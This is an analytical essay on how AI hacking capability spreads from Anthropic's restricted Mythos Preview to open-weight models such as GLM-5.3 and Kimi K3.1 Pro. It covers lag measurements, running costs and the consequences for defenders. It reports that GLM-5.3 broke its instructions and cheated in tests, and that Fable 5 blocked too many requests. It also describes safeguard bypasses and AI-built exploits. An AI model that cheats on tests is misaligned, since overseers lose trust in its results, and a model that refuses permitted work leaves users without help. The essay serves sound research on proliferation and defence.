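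The choice of tests can matter as much as their secrecy. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 130 days, a little over four months. Cloutier and colleagues used different benchmarks, on which R1 still fell short. On those benchmarks, open models took eight and a half months to match o1-preview, with DeepSeek's May 2025 update.

**Short and long tasks.** AISI gives models 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also has them attack simulated networks from beginning to end. One of these attacks takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but on the 32-step attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the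 32-step attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even when it came out.

It seems plausible that open models lag further on long tasks, since one failure can stop the whole attack. But AISI treats the evidence on long tasks as weaker because it has few test networks and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months also comes from long tasks, though not from hacking.

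A model can also be further behind in one subject than its score on a general index suggests. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the index that Raschka used. In a British and American study of hacking, it scored 32.2%, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Those percentages don't translate directly into months, but the gap suggests that K3 was more than three months behind in hacking.

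**Closed models that nobody outside has seen.** Like the lags between developers, these estimates leave out the time a closed model spends unreleased after training. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, 114 days passed before the release of Fable 5. Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December, 175 days after Fable 5 had reached the same score. Counting from the end of Anthropic's training, the delay would be 289 days, or more than nine months. (Amazon's model must also have existed for some time before its release, so the gap between the two builds was shorter than that.)

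The longer figure is the relevant one for the number of holders, because it covers the whole time from the first build until anyone can have the capability. The 175 days matter more to a company preparing its defences, unless it gets early access to the closed model.

### What it takes to run the weights

A holder also needs the hardware to run the weights. Kimi K3, on which Moonshot based K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Maier. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's B300, a chip for data centres, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a holder would need at least ten, or five after compressing each weight to half a byte. The compressed model would need 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each.

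Few people have that hardware at home, but organisations can rent it. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented servers with B300s and two slightly older types of chip. Any company, university or criminal group that can rent similar servers could do the same.

These models are cheap to use. AISI compared the cost of having each model process 100 million tokens in an attack on a simulated network, at its developer's advertised prices. The cost was about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

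The 71-fold cost difference between Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro overstates the saving, because V4-Pro didn't get as far. On the tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents, a 45-fold difference. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. A holder with its own chips would pay for electricity and hardware instead of these prices, so its costs could be higher or lower.

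More capable open models cost more to use, but not much more. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in AISI's December tests. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. With about $1,000 of computing, it built a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it. These sums would deter few people who already had a reason to attack.

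People who want to run a model at home have to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Epoch AI's later scores suggest this was still true in 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, came out in February with an ECI score of about 145, close to the 147 of OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier. Compressed to half a byte per weight, the model takes up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card, though compression usually reduces accuracy slightly.

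Holders therefore arrive in two waves. Organisations that can rent servers get a capability roughly four to ten months after its first release, depending on the test, and individuals can run it at home after about a year. The second wave could be far larger, and these individuals don't need a cloud company, which might notice what they are doing.

### A few companies' decisions

Open models lag closed ones by only a short time because a few companies choose to publish their weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, recalls that the open models people talked about used to almost always come from Meta. In the year to February 2026 they all came from China, where the leading publishers include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

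Companies can change their minds about publishing model weights. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in July 2024, but Epoch AI's data lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but sold only access to Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus. France's Mistral published Mixtral 8x22B but not Mistral Medium 3. Amazon moved toward openness with Ergo, now the best open model from an American company.

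Meta's retreat from open weights is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a leading publisher stops. Epoch AI's average for how far open models lag behind the best closed ones rose only from three months to four, because Chinese developers had already taken over as the leading publishers. The lag depends on the best model that anyone publishes, so one company willing to publish a strong model is enough to keep it short.

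The Chinese publishers might all stop releasing open models at once, though, if their government told them to. On Raschka's figures for 3 December, the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind the frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, published two days earlier, was 177 days behind. Without the Chinese models, open models would have lagged the frontier by about six months instead of three, and by more before Ergo was published.

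Money could also lead some of them to stop. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. Frontier training costs are rising faster than that, so Z.ai can keep up only with investors' help. Investors have been willing so far, and the stock market valued the company at about $65 billion in July. But they may eventually ask why a company gives away a product it could sell. Lambert expects that competition will push many smaller developers of open models into niches or other lines of business.

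Safety concerns have so far delayed releases of open weights but not prevented them. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps for 11 days before publishing the weights. Governments have mostly let companies decide whether to release weights. According to Mozilla, Washington considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly don't cover open ones.

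If every company stopped publishing weights tomorrow, people could still copy, adapt and host Kimi K3.1 Pro, and cheaper chips would let more of them run it. But open models' lag would grow from three months now to about 15 months a year from now. Home users would suffer most, because they depend on new small models that can do what last year's large ones could. Without those, they would have to wait for graphics cards with far more memory.

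If open releases ended, new developers could still reach the frontier, but each would add only itself to the number of holders. The number of developers would also grow more slowly, because many would find it harder to reach the frontier. Lambert credits much of the Chinese developers' progress to building on one another's published work.

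## Claude Mythos Preview, a capability first kept to a few users

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, but did not put it on sale because it considered the model too good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could secure their own code first. This programme, Project Glasswing, offered $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Other developers have since reached a similar level, and two of them have published their models' weights. We can therefore date the first build, the second build and wide access at least roughly.

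The case is only a small test of the four views, because nothing that followed came near the scale of an industrial revolution. Hacking ability may also be unusually easy to reproduce, since developers can train a model to hack entirely within a data centre. An ability that developers could build only with data from hospitals or building sites might spread much more slowly.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the hacking ability |
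|---|---|---|
| 25 March | OpenBSD fixes a 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic had found | Anthropic |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 50 partners |
| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 makes a similar but smaller jump | OpenAI's customers, at a lower level |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands Project Glasswing | About 200 partners, once the new ones meet security requirements |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5 to partners and Claude Fable 5 to everyone | Still only partners, because Fable 5 blocks hacking requests |
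| Late August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | Anyone with the hardware, at nearly the same level on one test |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone with the hardware |

The March date comes from *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), in which Willison traced the flaw to a fix in the records of the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic was therefore finding serious flaws nearly two weeks before the public heard of the model.

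### Danger, cost and publicity

Willison points out that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to advertise it, but he still thinks the caution is justified. In *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog "I've done some things", a programmer suspected that Anthropic limited access because the model cost too much to offer widely when the company was already short of computing capacity.

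Anthropic's prices give this some support. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the June releases, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 cost about half as much as Mythos Preview and twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, the previous flagship. Mythos Preview was therefore about four times as expensive as Opus 4.8. But cost can't explain why only Fable 5 went on general sale in June, since the two new models have the same price and differ only in Fable 5's safeguards.

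A week before that release, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that, to the company's knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to let it give everyone a model with these skills. Fable 5 avoided this problem by not answering hacking requests itself. Many users complained that it blocked too much.

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it. Mythos Preview was a real advance, most clearly in building exploits. In Anthropic's tests on known flaws in the Firefox browser, its earlier model Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit-building, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about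 three months ahead.

Older models were already good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, had reportedly checked it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. *Will It Mythos?* collected nine bugs that Mythos had found, and several other models could identify them when told exactly where to look. This is limited evidence of those models' skill, because finding where to look is much of the work and the collection included only bugs that Opus had already identified in the same test.

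### When others matched it

AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and confusing them makes the second build look earlier than it was. An early version completed the 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version completed it in six of ten. Glasswing partners had this newer version. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 was very close to the early version but much worse than the partners' version at building exploits.

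OpenAI had therefore nearly caught up in April. By July, four publicly available closed models had completed what appears to be the same 32-step attack, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A second developer had probably matched Mythos Preview within about three months.

It is harder to say when an open-weight model did. SecureWorld's *Alert* announced that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, had matched Mythos at finding bugs. That may even be true, given how good older models already were at it, but GLM-5.2 was far behind on complete attacks. These are the closest comparisons:

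| Test | Claude model | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the 32-step attack | Mythos Preview, early version: 22 | GLM-5.2: 11; Kimi K3: 17 |
| Working exploits in 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 | GLM-5.3: 50 |
| Complete attacks on a newer test network, in ten attempts | Mythos 5: 2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 |

The 410 attempts described in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) are the nearest thing to a match on the same test. A difference of six successes could easily be chance. But on Epoch AI's broader index of hacking ability, Barry found that GLM-5.3, released in August, scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview was announced. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks but broke its instructions and cheated in separate tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its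 way to correct answers*).

The evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview is stronger, though AISI compared it with Mythos 5, which is modestly better than Mythos Preview. Martin reports that Kimi completed the attack once on a harder version of the test network, while Mythos 5 fell just short. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but the results suggest that Kimi had at least reached the level of Mythos Preview.

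One open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview in under five months, and another probably caught up in just under seven. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend, so anyone could download the capability at about the time closed models would have reached it on that trend.

Restricting access to Mythos Preview may have forced rivals to develop more of their models' hacking skill themselves, since they couldn't easily distil a model they couldn't use. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve Kimi K3. Fable 5 didn't answer hacking requests and had been available for only about 19 days before Kimi K3 came out. If the accusation is true, both facts would help explain why K3 was much weaker at hacking than at general work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model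 is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to hack by letting it practise in controlled environments. US agencies accuse Z.ai of distillation too, but this training suggests that Z.ai developed at least part of the model's hacking ability itself.

### Scoring Anthropic's forecast

In April, Anthropic said only that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". On 2 June, it said it expected many other AI companies to have "Mythos-class" models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

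The first comparable open-weight models arrived sooner than Anthropic had forecast. On 29 September, less than four months after the forecast, Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that comparable models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. Anthropic was judging its own forecast and describing a competitor's product as dangerous, so a stricter judge might instead count Kimi K3.1 Pro as the first comparable model. Its weights came out five months after the forecast, which was still slightly earlier than predicted.

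The warning about safeguards was right, since testers had little trouble getting either model to attack simulated targets. The forecast of "many other companies" could still come true by June. Only OpenAI, Moonshot and, on a generous reading, Z.ai count so far. Anthropic never defined "Mythos-class", so people could dispute the result.

Simply applying the lag of six to ten months that AISI measured in 2025 would have worked about as well, predicting that an open model would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now expects open models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. They still trail it, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have broken into AISI's hardest test network, while Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both failed to.

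### While only one or two developers had it

By early June, the original Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Public records of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations rose to 2.4 times their 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May, according to Epoch AI. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said models from Anthropic and OpenAI had done a year's worth of trial attacks on its systems in under three weeks.

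Some of this probably didn't require Mythos Preview. The partners had a great deal of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if run with as much. OpenAI was also supporting defenders through a similar programme called Daybreak. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, said that AI-written bug reports had changed from "slop" to real ones about a month before Anthropic's announcement. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, was already spending hours a day on them.

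Still, a flaw only has to be found once. When OpenBSD fixed its 27-year-old flaw, every server that installed the update became safer, even if its owner had never heard of Anthropic. This best-shot effect is the clearest support in this case for the view that one build can be enough.

Anthropic wrote in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Its scan of open-source projects had already shown that maintainers could patch flaws only slowly. A second model equally good at finding flaws would mainly have added to the backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed, as the adoption view would predict. A model that wrote better patches could have reduced that backlog, and many partners were already using Mythos Preview for patching.

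Access was another limit. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools, but Glasswing had about 200 partners, at most one for every thousand potential users. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their code could do enormous harm, so they probably covered a much larger share of important software than of potential users.

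Having one of the strongest hacking models in the world gave Anthropic little power over its own government. When officials restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, the company switched both off the same day. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government believed that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which GPT-5.5 could also find. If so, the order took a model away from ordinary users, while attackers could still use GPT-5.5 to find the same flaws.

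On 8 December, Anthropic announced that it would not let any customer use Claude to help break encryption. Martin reports that the announcement followed accounts of America's National Security Agency pressuring AI companies. Mythos clearly hasn't shifted the balance of power between the company and its government, though a much more capable model might.

### Reacting to builds that had not happened yet

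Much of the urgency to fix software flaws came from the expectation that others would soon have the same capability. If nobody else could ever have built such a model and Anthropic could have kept its weights secure, attackers would have been no better at finding flaws than before, and software companies could have taken years to fix them.

Anthropic justified Project Glasswing as a head start for defenders before more people could use such capabilities. On 22 June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also prepared for wider use by encouraging organisations to strengthen their basic security and use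 AI in their own defence.

Some responses didn't depend on a forecast. Anthropic's partners repaired particular flaws because Mythos Preview had found them, and the American government restricted Fable 5 because it thought people could already misuse it. But a forecast also contributed to many of the repairs, because a company has a reason to fix any serious flaw it learns of and a stronger reason to fix it quickly if it expects attackers to find it soon.

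Expecting later builds can therefore change what people do before those builds happen. But the expectation led to far more warnings than finished repairs. Axios reported that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations, even as GLM-5.2 showed how quickly Chinese developers were advancing.

By June, OpenAI had also nearly matched Mythos Preview. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A second developer was therefore less of a worry than a developer that would let the capability out of its control.

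### After the weights were public

Like Anthropic, Z.ai restricted access at first, but only briefly. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Baptista and Chen report that the company presented the launch as a challenge to Mythos's restricted access, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. The complaint was reasonable, since Glasswing had left most of them out. But the two-week delay was less than half the median time organisations take to finish fixing flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

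Publication gave people with little expertise an ability that had previously required skill or access to a restricted model. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to compromise all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack was cheap, but building a realistic test environment and running preliminary tests brought the total cost above $100,000. They spent about the same amount on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, which failed. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Both browsers now get weekly updates, but the fastest attack took only 12 hours to develop.

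Signs of harm are harder to interpret. According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. The "Black October" flaws then affected popular products such as GitLab, and the Wall Street Journal reported that emergency response teams were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. Lambert warns against drawing strong conclusions from this incident, because cryptocurrency companies have suffered large thefts for years.

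Before the October disclosures, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said at the time that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. The calm after GLM-5.3's release counts against Wiblin's prediction, but it doesn't show that an April release would have been equally harmless, because by late August defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months.

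The head start may not explain much of the calm, though, because maintainers had patched so few of the open-source flaws by late May. Attackers also rarely reveal which model they used, and a group that broke into a network in September might still be hiding there. Lambert has since doubted the word "fine". He now expects an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry maintains software, and he expects the people who run the largest digital products to feel it first.
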